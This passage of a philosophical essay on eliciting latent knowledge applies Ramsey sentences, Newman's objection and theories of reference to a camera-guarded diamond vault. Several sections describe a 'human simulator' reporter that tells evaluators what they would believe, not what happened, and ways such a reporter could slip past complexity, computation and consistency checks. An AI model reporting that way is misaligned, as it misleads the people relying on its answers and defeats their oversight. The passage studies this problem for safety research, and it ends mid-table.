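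The same difficulty arises if we allow only causal relations, as Papineau's advice about "causes" might suggest. If we also replace "causes" with a variable, Newman's proof shows that some set of pairs can serve as its value.

Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of structural realism. The owner of the vault need not worry about this, because she wants to know whether her diamond is safe and may use any knowledge she has, structural or not.

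Dewar argues that even if we let structural realists limit the relations, the Ramsey sentence still does not capture a theory's structure. If it did, two theories would have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. He tests this condition under different limits on the relations, and we can restate his examples in terms of the vault.

First, if the variables range over an arbitrary list of natural conditions, the test can give different results for two wordings of the same theory. "At some time the diamond is present" and "at some time the diamond is not gone" are the same theory, since we can define "gone" as "not present". Their Ramsey sentences are "some natural condition holds at some time" and "some natural condition fails at some time". If the only natural condition is one that always holds, the first Ramsey sentence is true and the second is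 false, so this test is too strict.

The obvious repair is to require the list to include everything we can define from the conditions already on it. The two Ramsey sentences then agree, but the test is too lenient. Take the theory "whenever the camera is honest, the diamond is present". Its Ramsey sentence is that there are two conditions, the second of which holds whenever the first does. This is always true, since we can choose the same condition twice. So the theory's Ramsey sentence is logically equivalent to that of the empty theory "the diamond is present or it is not".

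Allowing definitions may also remove the limit altogether. In the vault machine with ten states, each state has a different combination of values for the four variables, so we can define any of the 1,024 yes-or-no functions by joining descriptions of states with "or". Melia and Saatsi make the same point about worlds in which every object has a quality that no other object has.

Dewar suggests that structural realists should specify when two theories share a structure, rather than look for a sentence that expresses a theory's structure. His candidate criterion is a pair of translations between the theories that undo each other. A translation that sends both "camera honest" and "diamond present" to the same condition would fail, because no translation back could recover the difference. His argument leaves open whether restricting the relations could single out the right referent for a particular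 word, which is all the owner needs.

### Cheap truth

Suppose a reporter searches for its own translation by assigning a function of the predictor's state to each of the owner's words, and gives only answers that are true under that assignment. Engineers train it by comparing its answers with a teacher's. If nothing limits the functions, the reporter can pass with any assignment that makes the teacher's answers true.

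Suppose the teacher answers the question "Is the diamond there?" for 1,000 videos, and the predictor is in a different state for each one. Then some function of the state reproduces all 1,000 answers, including the mistaken ones. Such a function would exist even if the teacher had tossed a coin for each answer, so its existence is no evidence that the predictor represents a diamond. If the next video puts the predictor in a new state, some functions that fit all the earlier answers give yes and others give no.

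A writer on ELK has called this the problem of cheap model-theoretic truth. In logic, a sentence is true in a model if it is true under the model's interpretation of its words, and there are usually many interpretations to choose from. A reporter could even predict the teacher's answer and then construct an interpretation that makes it true. Logicians have known how to build a model for any consistent set of first-order sentences since Kurt Gödel proved his completeness theorem.

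Such a reporter would meet the definition of a direct translator but give the same answers as a human simulator. So the distinction between the two means little until something limits the functions. A similar theorem holds for neural networks when researchers put no limit on how they re-describe the internal state.

Training would probably rule out both a table of 1,000 unrelated answers and the reporter that says "banana" in 2022. But that gives the owner no reason to think that the function training produces is about her diamond.

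### What a mapping must hold fixed

The ten-state machine shows what a limit has to achieve. In four of its states, the picture shows a diamond and the seal is broken. In two of these four, the diamond is really there, and in the other two the camera is sending a recording. Suppose we swap the first pair with the second and leave the other six states where they are. The picture and the seal stay the same in every position, but the correct translation becomes the backwards one that also fitted the owner's theory.

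So any sentence about the picture, the seal, "diamond present" and "camera honest" that is true under the correct translation is also true under the backwards one. The owner can't rule out the backwards translation by adding more true sentences in the same vocabulary. A mapping is determined only if every rearrangement of the states that preserves what we hold fixed also leaves the mapping unchanged. The 24 orderings of the objects in the vault are the extreme case, where we held nothing fixed and so allowed every rearrangement.

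So we have to hold fixed something that the swap would change. One candidate is the effect of switching the camera to a live picture. If the diamond is there, the picture stays the same, but if the diamond is gone and the camera was sending a recording, the picture changes to an empty pedestal. A mapping that must preserve the effect of this switch can't exchange the two kinds of state. In the SmartVault, the switch may be easy to identify, because the predictor takes the building's actions as input and the people who built it know which input is which command. This is one place where Votsis's regress of background theories stops for practical purposes.

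Two further requirements are needed, although they don't single out an interpretation by themselves. The reporter must use one mapping for all questions and all videos, or it could use a new interpretation for each answer. The engineers must also decide which functions are allowed before they see which ones agree with the teacher, or they could always find a reason to allow the function that fits.

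If no available command would expose the thief's recording, the state with the diamond and the state with the recording lead to the same pictures whatever the owner does, so a mapping that respects only commands and pictures cannot distinguish them. The mapping also has to respect something inside the machine, such as which of the machine's variables are computed from which others.

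## Why a predictor of human beliefs can fit the role of a concept

If we hold only the pictures and the commands fixed, several variables in a machine's model can fit what the vault's owner believes about her diamond. One is the rival mentioned at the start, the conclusion she would reach about the diamond after watching the video. It needs separate attention because any machine that predicts the video has the information to compute it, and because her beliefs can be truer of it than of the diamond.

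### Answering from the video alone

Christiano has a compact notation for the owner's side of the problem. Her world model has four parts:

- S is the set of histories she can conceive of, each a complete course of events in the vault.
- P gives each history a probability before she has seen anything.
- Ω is the set of possible videos.
- O is a function that gives the video each history would produce.

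When she sees a video ω, she updates these probabilities just as in a Bayes net. Another function, Answer, turns a question q and a probability distribution over histories into a reply. If she reasons perfectly, her reply is

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The machine has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and function O′, but the same set of videos. The translation we want is a function c that takes each machine history to one of hers. In this notation, the direct translator's answer is

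IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

We can also get from the machine's histories to hers without c. We take a machine history s′, compute its video O′(s′), and ask which of her histories could have produced that video:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

A reporter that uses c* is a human simulator. Suppose in s′ a thief has taken the diamond and faked the picture perfectly. Then c maps s′ to a history with a fake picture, but c* maps it almost entirely to histories in which the diamond is on its pedestal. We can construct c* from just her model and the video the machine outputs, without knowing how the machine represents diamonds.

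Let B be the variable that is "there" when she would conclude from the video that the diamond is there, and "gone" otherwise. B is a function of the machine's state, because the video is. A search for functions that fit her theory would therefore include B, like any other function of that state, as a candidate for the referent of "the diamond is there".

### Her beliefs, one by one

In this example, with invented numbers, the machine and the owner distinguish the same four cases but give them different probabilities. The owner's probability for perfect fakes is a tenth of the machine's.

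| Case | Machine's probability | Owner's probability | Video | Diamond | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no theft | 0.90 | 0.900 | clean picture of the diamond | there | there |
| theft, nobody touches the camera | 0.06 | 0.070 | empty pedestal | gone | gone |
| theft, clumsy fake | 0.03 | 0.029 | diamond, with the edge of a screen in view | gone | gone |
| theft, undetectable fake | 0.01 | 0.001 | clean picture of the diamond | gone | there |

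After seeing a clean picture, she thinks the diamond is there with probability 0.900 / 0.901, or 99.9 percent. B matches whether the diamond is there 99 percent of the time, and always does if every fake is detectable.

We can now check whether some of her beliefs about the diamond are true of it, and whether they stay true if we put B in its place.

| Belief | True of the diamond? | True of B? |
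|---|---|---|
| If the pedestal looks empty, it is gone. | yes | yes |
| If the edge of a screen is in view, it is gone. | yes | yes |
| If the picture is clean, it is there 99.9 percent of the time. | nearly (98.9 percent) | more nearly (100 percent) |
| If I switch the camera off, it stays where it is. | yes | yes |
| If a thief takes it, it is gone. | yes | depends on "a thief takes it" |
| Two identical videos can come from a vault where it is there and a vault where it is gone. | yes | no |
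| It helps cause the picture, and the picture does not cause it. | yes | no, if "causes" keeps its usual meaning |

B passes the camera test because it is a conclusion rather than a picture, and someone who has just seen the diamond will normally conclude that it is still there when the screen goes dark. On the belief about clean pictures, B differs from her figure by about a tenth of a percentage point, while the diamond differs by a full point. A reporter that gave HumanAnswer as a probability would match her figure exactly.

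The belief about thieves is false of B in the last case if "a thief takes it" refers to real thefts. But that phrase needs a translation too. If we match it to "she would conclude from the video that a thief took it", the belief is true of B in all four cases. We can do the same for all her words at once:

1. Suppose she is certain of a sentence, meaning that it is true in every history to which P gives a probability above zero.
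2. For each video, find the most probable of her histories that could have produced it, and let all her words describe that history.
3. Updating on a video only removes histories, so P must have given this one a probability above zero from the start.
4. Therefore the sentence is true under this translation, whatever state the machine is in.

The human simulator's translation makes all these beliefs true, including any that are false of the real vault, unless the video is one she thought impossible, which no history she considered possible could have produced. If she were certain that nobody could fake a clean picture, the correct translation would make that belief false in one case in a hundred, while the human simulator's would make it true every time. This argument covers only sentences about one history at a time. The belief about identical videos compares histories, so B can fail to satisfy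 it.

### The dilemma

A candidate for "the diamond is there" assigns "there" or "gone" to each of the four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidates. In the next table, we add her beliefs one at a time and count how many candidates fit all the beliefs added so far.

| Beliefs so far | Candidates that fit | Is the diamond one of them? | Is B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is there in some cases and gone in others | 14 | yes | yes |
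| … and gone if the pedestal looks empty | 7 | yes | yes |
| … and gone if the edge of a screen is in view | 3 | yes | yes |
| … and there if the picture is clean | 1 | no | yes |

The diamond is never the only candidate left. The belief that finally singles out a candidate also excludes the diamond.

She might replace the last belief with a more careful one, that a clean picture is usually right but can mislead. B doesn't fit this belief, because it has the same value for all clean pictures. In our example that leaves only the diamond, but a real predictor distinguishes many more cases. Suppose that in 0.01 of the 0.90 without a theft, a moth is sitting behind the pedestal where the camera can't see it. One candidate is "gone" when the moth is there or when the video shows a theft, and "there" during an undetectable theft. It is "there" in 0.90 of the 0.91 with a clean picture, as the diamond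 is, so it fits the more careful belief equally well. The more careful belief therefore excludes B but still leaves too many candidates.

The general argument is as follows:

1. Suppose a standard connects a concept's role to the machine only through terms for observations.
2. If the role contains few beliefs about observations, many functions of the machine's state fit it. This is a milder form of Newman's objection.
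3. As we saw with the Ramsey sentence, if the role contains enough of them to leave one function, and each belief is about one state at a time, that function depends on the observations alone.
4. What a person would conclude from the observations is a function of this kind, and it fits the beliefs she is certain of even where they are false.
5. So the standard either fails to single out a variable or singles out one that cannot reveal an undetectable theft.

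This argument is not an established theorem, and people can reject its assumptions. The role might include terms for something other than observations, it might include beliefs that compare states, or there might be a principled limit on the functions.

One of Christiano and colleagues' own proposals faces the same dilemma. Suppose the predictor's variables describe quarks. A person might not know which arrangement of quarks is a diamond, but she knows that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and come from the Earth's mantle. Christiano and colleagues propose searching a family of functions for one that fits these facts. They expect a few facts to be enough, so that everything else people know about diamonds can be used to check the result. But they point out that the search will return the human simulator unless the family excludes it, and they aren't sure that a suitable family exists.

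### Adding what people know about tampering

The owner could try to include more beliefs about tampering in the role. Christiano and colleagues consider training in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then reports what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. The observer checks for numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies this observer gives wrong answers in training.

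But a reporter could copy a more careful observer, one who checks for all hundred weaknesses. It would then be right in every case the operator can set up, but it would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows, such as a way to corrupt the camera's memory with innocent-looking operations. Christiano and colleagues also consider AI assistants that help people learn more. They reply that gradient descent, the procedure that trains the predictor, may learn some things with far less computation than any process people can follow. The reporter could then copy the best-informed person that the available computation can produce. As people learn more, B becomes the conclusion of a better-informed person, though it is still wrong about whatever that person can't detect.

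### The same problem with rewards

Friedl and colleagues describe the training problem using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two additional kinds of variable, one for an agent's decisions and one for the utility it receives. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. These variables are observable to the agent, and all the others are latent.

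In the example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports do not record sunshine, but sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI can make a good guess about it. The developers see only the same reports, so they can't grade an answer by whether it was sunny. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the AI's utility.

Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the real environment and another for the agent's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it matches the environment diagram, while honesty, in the sense defined earlier, depends only on the belief diagram. They prove that, in almost all environments that meet certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent is honest exactly when it is truthful, provided that its observations determine the answer. In those cases, rewarding true answers would also reward honesty,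 if someone could always check which answers are true.

In practice, an evaluator rewards answers that match her own best guess. Friedl and colleagues first consider an evaluator who makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that does as well as possible in training then gives her judgment instead of its own. In the vault, suppose training includes the undetectable fakes and the machine has information that reveals them. An honest reporter gets the reward 99 percent of the time, but a reporter that predicts the evaluator's conclusion gets it every time. Random slips don't have this effect, because no agent can predict them.

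In the proof, one reward rule rewards an agent for giving the true answer, and the other rewards it for agreeing with the evaluator. If she makes no mistakes in training, the best behaviour in training is the same under both rules. It differs only in situations where she would be wrong. A training strategy that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training may therefore produce an agent that follows either rule.

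The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It applies only to indifferent strategies, so it doesn't rule out one that also favours some kinds of internal computation over others. ARC tried several such strategies, and each corresponds to something we could add to a standard.

### Causes and the order of computation

The most obvious addition is the belief that the diamond helps cause the picture and not the reverse. Christiano and colleagues say that people really want to know about this kind of causal history. A video of happy people may come from a camera pointed at a moving picture, from actors, or from somebody sending false data. All these histories lead to the same video, but only because someone has worked to make it look normal.

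Within the history that a human simulator reconstructs, the diamond causes the picture. So the belief excludes B only if "causes" refers to something in the machine. One suggestion is that it refers to the order in which the predictor computes its variables. The predictor computes the video last, so we should be suspicious of a reporter that needs the video. Christiano and colleagues propose letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's internal values to read and penalising it for all the computation that produced them. They also penalise the reporter's own computation, since it could otherwise read the earliest values and work out everything else itself.

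Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long after he has left. A direct translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because the owner's conclusion depends on that.

The counterexample involves a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At this point the predictor has not yet computed whether he will steal it, but it has computed enough to settle that the owner will believe it is safe. When the predictor is very large, each further value takes a lot of computation. The reporter that uses the least computation therefore reports that the diamond is safe as soon as it finds an argument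 that the diamond will be there or an argument that the owner will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, training may produce a reporter that uses it.

This counterexample also weakens the causal belief as a standard. In the story, the robber takes the diamond only if the owner will be fooled, so her future belief is not always downstream of the facts about the diamond, either in the machine's computation or in the vault. A better test would change the picture and check whether the candidate variable changes with it, which requires intervening on the machine's internal values.

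### Choosing the simplest candidate

When several candidates fit, we might choose the simplest, which in training means penalising complex reporters. This seems at first to favour the direct translator, because it needs to specify only how the machine represents each human concept, while the human simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons and a method of inference. Christiano and colleagues also consider training a reporter for a single question, so that the direct translator would need to specify only a few concepts.

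They object that the human model has a fixed size, while the translator can get longer as the predictor grows. To count the people in a room, a translator might have to go through rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields, and each layer makes it more complicated. In the Game of Life example, a translator must contain the whole pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length is proportional to the number of cells. The rules people use to predict those objects grow more slowly. If the human model took a million symbols and the translator needed one symbol per cell, the penalty would favour the translator for patterns below a million cells and the simulator for larger ones.

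Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. But they find it plausible that translation is already complex for existing networks. The human simulator may also be easier to implement than it looks, because a predictor that forecasts people's behaviour already contains a model of them, which the reporter could reuse.

A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. A direct translator may save a lot of computation by using inferences the predictor has already made. But if the training questions need only easy inferences in the human model, the time those inferences take doesn't grow with the size of the predictor. A direct translator for a predictor with 10¹³ variables may have to look at many of them to answer one question. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty than about the one for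 complexity, since well-chosen hard questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

Another idea is to penalise reporters that work with too many predictors. A human simulator only needs to find the video, so it would give sensible answers with almost any predictor, whereas a direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. But a bad reporter could contain a description of the right predictor, check a few details of the predictor it is given before each answer, and give nonsense if they don't match. It would then work with only one predictor, like a direct translator. The description would be short if the predictor followed simple laws, even if it had an enormous number of variables.

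### Consistency across questions and videos

An evaluator who looks at one answer at a time can't notice patterns across many answers. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a pattern that might expose a human simulator. Suppose a vault's actions have a 1 percent chance of stopping a robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems wrong. Some actions have an innocent-looking property X, such as reading one memory location repeatedly. In the machine's model, tampering has a 49 percent probability when X is present. The owner can see X but doesn't know it matters, so she still puts the probability of tampering at 1 percent.

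When X is present, the diamond looks safe in about half of the videos. In the owner's model, a successful defence and tampering are equally likely explanations. A human simulator will therefore report tampering in about 25 percent of the videos with X and a successful defence in another 25 percent. It will almost never report both, although they would occur together in about 6 percent of these videos if they were independent. A direct translator reports tampering in 49 percent and a successful defence in 1 percent, with no connection between the two. So we could penalise reporters for such negative correlations.

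But a bad reporter could correct its answers. It could start as a human simulator, look for properties like X that would produce suspicious correlations, and adjust its answers until the correlations disappeared. It would need to know how the owner is wrong about the effects of X. Running the whole predictor many times would take a lot of compute, but a model between the owner's and the predictor in size might be enough. If the owner's model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N could find many of her mistakes with little compute. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still favour the direct translator. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

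The proposal that most excited Christiano and colleagues at the time was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. The owner believes that if the diamond is in the room at minute 10, it will probably be there at minute 11. A direct translator's answers fit this belief because something in the predictor behaves as she expects diamonds to behave, while a human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story about each video that she would find consistent. Once we know about that search, consistency is no longer evidence that the reporter has found the diamond. They admit they can't yet say exactly what counts as a reason for consistency. In the simplest case they imagine, one neuron in the predictor stands for the diamond being in the room at minute 10, another stands for it being there at minute 11, and a large weight connects the two.

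## When the description is partly false

One mistaken belief about thieves was enough to leave "diamond present" without a referent in the vault machine. Any theory with a false clause has this problem. Suppose the owner has ten beliefs about her diamond, and write Bᵢ(x) for "the i-th belief is true of x". The Ramsey sentence is

∃x (B₁(x) and B₂(x) and … and B₁₀(x))

If nothing has all ten properties, this sentence is false, even if her stone has nine of them. On a strict reading, "the diamond" then names nothing. Most words would name nothing on this reading, since people have false beliefs about almost everything. Lewis noticed this problem and remarked that scientific theories are "often nearly realized but rarely realized".

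### Two ways to allow for mistakes

Suppose the detective in the country-house story gets one detail wrong and says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, when it was really 11:37. His story is then true of nobody, but if we correct the time, it is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard. Lewis calls these three a near-realization of the story, and he lets "X", "Y" and "Z" name them. In general, the terms of a theory name whatever comes nearest to realizing it, as long as there is only one nearest candidate and it is near enough. He admits that a near-realization is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand".

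*How to Define Theoretical Terms* contains a more formal version. Given a theory T, we look for a slightly weaker theory T′, implied by T, whose exact realizers are all and only the near-realizers of T. T′ then defines the terms, and the rest of T becomes further claims about the things T′ has named. If the owner believes that nobody can cut a diamond, a stone can still be her diamond even though that belief is false of it. But we can write down T′ only after we have decided which candidates are near enough, so T′ does not help us decide.

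The other remedy is the cluster that Lewis uses for common opinion. Instead of joining all the beliefs with "and", we form every conjunction of most of them and join these conjunctions with "or". If at least eight of the owner's ten beliefs have to be true, the number of conjunctions is

C(10, 8) + C(10, 9) + C(10, 10) = 45 + 10 + 1 = 56

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k beliefs from ten. The 45 conjunctions of exactly eight beliefs would do just as well, because anything that satisfies nine or ten also satisfies eight. The definition has the same effect as a vote with equal weights and a pass mark of 80 percent. If "most" means more than half, there are 386 conjunctions.

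The two remedies can give different answers. Suppose one stone has all ten properties and another has eight. If the referent is the nearest realizer, it is the first stone. But both stones satisfy the disjunction of 56 conjunctions, and under Lewis's rule the terms of a theory with two realizers refer to nothing. A sensible compromise is to use the pass mark to decide which candidates are near enough, then choose the nearest.

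### How near is near enough?

Papineau objects that if "most" means "more than half", the definition is more exact than the way people use words. It also requires us to count beliefs, which was already a problem for equal weights. Papineau would rather require a "large enough" set of beliefs and leave the phrase vague. The vagueness is harmless if one thing qualifies even when we set the requirement high, and nothing else qualifies even when we set it low.

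Counting also ignores how wrong a belief is. The detective was off by twenty minutes about when Y went to the attic, but the count would be the same if he had been off by twenty years. We could measure the size of each error instead, but then we would need a way to compare an error about a time with an error about a weight, and the theory doesn't include one.

Some beliefs may also be too important to give up. Lewis considers the idea that nobody can believe she is in pain without being in pain. If this were a strict requirement, nothing that violated it would be even a near-realizer. A person whose brain even once entered the state that normally counts as believing she is in pain, without the state that normally counts as pain, would then have no pain, no beliefs and no other mental states, because the theory defines all these terms together. Lewis neither accepts nor rejects the requirement.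 The owner would have a similar problem if she insisted that an intact seal guarantees an honest camera. One exception would leave both "diamond present" and "camera honest" without a referent.

We also have to decide which version of the theory defines its terms. If the owner's current beliefs define "diamond", the holism objection returns, and an AI that corrects one of her beliefs also changes the question she was asking. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* considers the alternative that words keep the meaning they had when a theory introduced them. This works only if we allow near-realizers, because every later correction implies that the original theory was false. It also has the odd result that a historian of physics knows more than a physicist about what "electron" means. Lewis hoped the truth was somewhere in between but did not know what such a position would look like.

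### Phlogiston

In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that everything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston and releases it as it burns. They thought that a candle in a closed jar goes out when the air can take up no more phlogiston. They also thought that a metal that crumbles to powder when heated has lost its phlogiston, and that charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, can restore it. Chemists now explain all this with oxygen, which burning things take from the air.

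Lewis thinks nothing comes close to fitting the phlogiston theory, so "phlogiston" doesn't refer to anything. But the lack of oxygen fits the theory better than one might expect.

| Belief about phlogiston | Is it true of the lack of oxygen? |
|---|---|
| A burning candle passes it to the air. | yes, because the candle uses up the air's oxygen |
| The candle goes out when the air is full of it. | yes |
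| Charcoal passes it to the powder, which turns back into metal. | yes, because the charcoal removes the powder's oxygen |
| It is a substance. | no |
| Whatever loses it becomes lighter. | no, because a metal gains weight when it takes up oxygen |

Three of the five beliefs are true, so with equal weights and a requirement of more than half, "phlogiston" would refer to the lack of oxygen. If being a substance is essential to phlogiston, the word refers to nothing. Papineau thinks it obviously doesn't refer. He counts it against causal theories of reference that they threaten to make "phlogiston" refer to air without oxygen, which is presumably what the chemists had in their jars. Causal theories also struggle to give "neutrino" and "quark" a referent, because physicists introduced these words before they had any experimental sample to name. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory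 for Scientific Terms*, describes the same trade-off and proposes combining the two kinds of theory, since description theories can't explain how a word keeps its referent when the theory changes and causal theories make reference too easy.

Whether a translation works depends on what the person asking wants to know. If a chemist asks whether the air in a jar is full of phlogiston, answering "yes" correctly warns him that a candle won't burn there. But if he asks how much the phlogiston weighs, there is no good number to give him. Similarly, telling people that "miasma was present" correctly warns them of an infection but encourages them to believe in bad air.

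### Newton's mass

The phlogiston theory has at best one poor candidate, whereas Newton's theory of mass has two good ones. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, the momentum of a body is

p = m₀v / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. The quantity m₀ is the rest mass, which is the same at every speed. The relativistic mass is M = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²), which grows as the body speeds up. At 60 percent of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms.

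| Newtonian belief | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass is the same at every speed. | yes | no |
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | no | yes |
| Force is mass times acceleration. | no | only if the force is at right angles to the motion |

The physics blog Of Particular Significance uses the failure in the last row to argue against relativistic mass, though it reverses the directions, claiming that the equation holds for a force along the motion. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* defends relativistic mass on the grounds that a body's mass is its resistance to acceleration, which grows with speed. So people who agree about the physics still disagree about which Newtonian beliefs matter most.

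If the two candidates come equally close to fitting Newton's theory, Lewis's rule for ties implies that "mass" in that theory named nothing. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" would then not have been true when a Newtonian said it, which is hard to believe. Hartry Field proposed a better treatment in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that nothing determines which of the two quantities the Newtonians' word referred to, and that it partially referred to both.

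A natural rule for such words is that a sentence is true if it is true of both candidates, false if false of both, and otherwise neither. The sentence about the Earth and the Moon is then true. "A body's mass stays the same as it speeds up" is neither, because it is true only of rest mass. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres per second, the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, so the Newtonians had no practical reason to notice that they were talking about two things.

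This rule suits a translator better than Lewis's does. If two functions of a machine's variables fit the owner's concept equally well, the reporter can still answer every question on which they agree, but it has to recognise the questions on which they differ.

### Beliefs that define and beliefs that don't

Papineau would not give all beliefs an equal say. If we call the groups in his three-way division Yes (the beliefs that definitely help to define a term), Perhaps and No, an imprecise term has a definite referent when

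1. exactly one thing satisfies everything in Yes, and
2. that thing also satisfies everything in Perhaps.

Every belief in No can be false without affecting the referent. Undecided beliefs need not affect it either. For example, nobody has decided whether having a nucleus is part of the definition of an atom, but the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate do have nuclei, so "atom" refers to the same things either way. People may also sort their beliefs differently and refer to the same thing. The owner and her jeweller refer to the same stone if, for each of them, only that stone satisfies everything in Yes and it also satisfies everything in Perhaps.

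Papineau suggests sorting beliefs by asking people what they would say if a belief turned out to be false. If they would say there are no such things after all, the belief belongs in Yes. If they would say they had been wrong about these things, it belongs in No. If they can't decide, it belongs in Perhaps. This question is easier to answer than one about numerical weights.

If more than one thing fits Yes, condition 1 fails. Papineau thinks this is true of "mass", because both rest mass and relativistic mass fit Newton's definition of mass as proportional to the amount of matter. If only one thing fits Yes but some belief in Perhaps is false of it, condition 2 fails, and it is unclear whether the term refers at all. For example, people used to assume that a straight line, the shortest path between two points, obeys Euclid's geometry, but physicists found that the shortest paths in space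 don't. The earlier use of "straight line" doesn't settle whether physical space has no straight lines or has some that aren't Euclidean.

Papineau thinks that when a description is partly false, we simply have to decide how to use the word. Scientists once believed that electricity and caloric, the supposed substance of heat, were both fluids that flow between bodies. Both beliefs were false, yet we now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. Papineau finds no principle behind the difference, and suspects it depends on whether the scientists who revised a theory wanted to continue a tradition or break with it. This doesn't worry him, because by then the scientists know the facts and are only choosing words.

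The vault's owner is in a worse position. If her concept is unclear in this way, the reporter's training may determine how the reporter interprets it, and she may never learn that there was a choice to make.

### Believing the Ramsey sentence without settling the reference

The question of what a faulty term refers to may be avoidable. Scientific realists believe that successful theories are at least approximately true. Their opponents point to successful theories that turned out to be false, such as the theories of caloric, phlogiston and the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. According to *The Pessimistic Induction, the Flight to Reference and the Metaphysical Zoo* (2003), this debate has become stuck on whether the central terms of such theories refer.

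Pierre Cruse and David Papineau (2002), in *Scientific realism without reference*, propose that realists should believe only that a successful theory's Ramsey sentence is approximately true. To form this sentence for the ether theory, we replace "ether" with a variable, which leaves the claim that something carries light, vibrates, and so on. Much of this is true of the electromagnetic field. We can accept that much without deciding whether "ether" referred to the field or to nothing.

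The philosopher Mark Newman (2005), in *Ramsey Sentence Realism as an Answer to the Pessimistic Meta-Induction*, thinks this is an advance on earlier forms of structural realism, but he objects to its reliance on words that we understood beforehand. (He should not be confused with Max Newman, whose objection dates from 1928.) His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A Ramsey sentence keeps its O-terms, and it can't be even approximately true unless these refer.
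2. Many O-terms come from earlier theories. A new theory may use "oxygen" as an O-term, but not "caloric".
3. To tell the good O-terms from the bad, we have to know which terms of earlier theories refer.
4. So the proposal needs an account of reference after all.

Cruse and Papineau anticipate this objection and reply that some words, perhaps including "causes", need not get their meaning from any theory. Newman finds no argument that such a basic vocabulary exists, and points out that many philosophers think theories influence even the words we use to report observations. He adds that "mass" has different properties in classical and relativistic physics, so two Ramsey sentences that both contain the word may not be about the same quantity.

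The objection about O-terms seems right, and it applies to the vault, where finding the O-terms in the machine's model was already a problem. Max Newman's objection also becomes more serious, because it is even easier to make a Ramsey sentence approximately true than exactly true. Cruse, in *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization* (2005), denies that the most defensible version of the view is open to Newman's objection.

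Still, the proposal suggests a useful answer. If a reporter can't tell whether anything in the model should be called "the diamond", it can describe what is there in words that do have a translation. For example, it could tell the owner what she needs to know by saying, "The thing on the pedestal weighs two grams, contains no carbon and was not there yesterday."

### From "refers" to "exists"

Some philosophers argue that there are no beliefs or desires, because common-sense psychology is a false theory. In 1990 Stephen Stich and two colleagues argued that beliefs don't exist if no state of the brain has the causal structure that common sense gives them. According to Papineau, Stich soon came to think that there was no fact of the matter about whether beliefs exist, partly because our intuitions don't settle what "belief" refers to.

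Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, set out this kind of argument step by step:

1. Common-sense psychology is a theory, and "belief" is one of its terms.
2. The theory is badly wrong.
3. The central terms of a badly wrong theory refer to nothing.
4. So "belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.
6. So there are no beliefs.

William Lycan accepts step 1 and thinks step 2 may well be true, but he rejects step 3 because he prefers a causal theory of reference, on which a word can refer to something that people are badly wrong about. He therefore expects "belief" to refer to some inner state that carries information, and uses step 5 to conclude that beliefs exist.

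Bishop and Stich agree that step 5 is obvious, since no relation between words and things could be reference if it made step 5 false. But step 3 assumes that reference is one relation, and Lycan's argument assumes it is another. At most one of these relations can make step 5 true, and neither side has shown that its own does. Bishop and Stich don't claim that this is impossible to show, but they have no idea how one would begin. Deflationists, who hold that there is nothing more to reference than principles like step 5, need no further argument for that step. But they can't establish step 4 without first finding out whether there are beliefs.

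The same gap appears when a reporter answers the owner. It uses some standard to match "the diamond" to something in the machine's model, finds that this thing is not in the room, and answers that the diamond is gone. The standard could be near-realization, the disjunction of conjunctions or Papineau's division, and choosing the one we like best doesn't make the answer true. As with training methods, though, a single clear failure can refute a standard. If we carry the stone out of the room and the thing the standard selects is still on the pedestal, the standard is wrong.

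### A diamond that consists of atoms

Suppose the machine's variables describe individual atoms. The owner's concept of a diamond includes the common idea that a solid object is uniform all the way through and that no part of it moves while it is at rest. In the machine's model, no single atom is a diamond, and the atoms of a crystal vibrate all the time. So nothing in the model satisfies everything she believes about diamonds.

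The table lists ten of her beliefs and four candidates. For the first two candidates, a thief has taken the gem and left a glass replica of the same weight. For the last two, he has instead cut the gem, taken 0.8 grams, and left a piece weighing 1.2 grams on the pedestal.

| Belief about the diamond | Stolen gem | Replica | Piece left after the cut | All the original carbon after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
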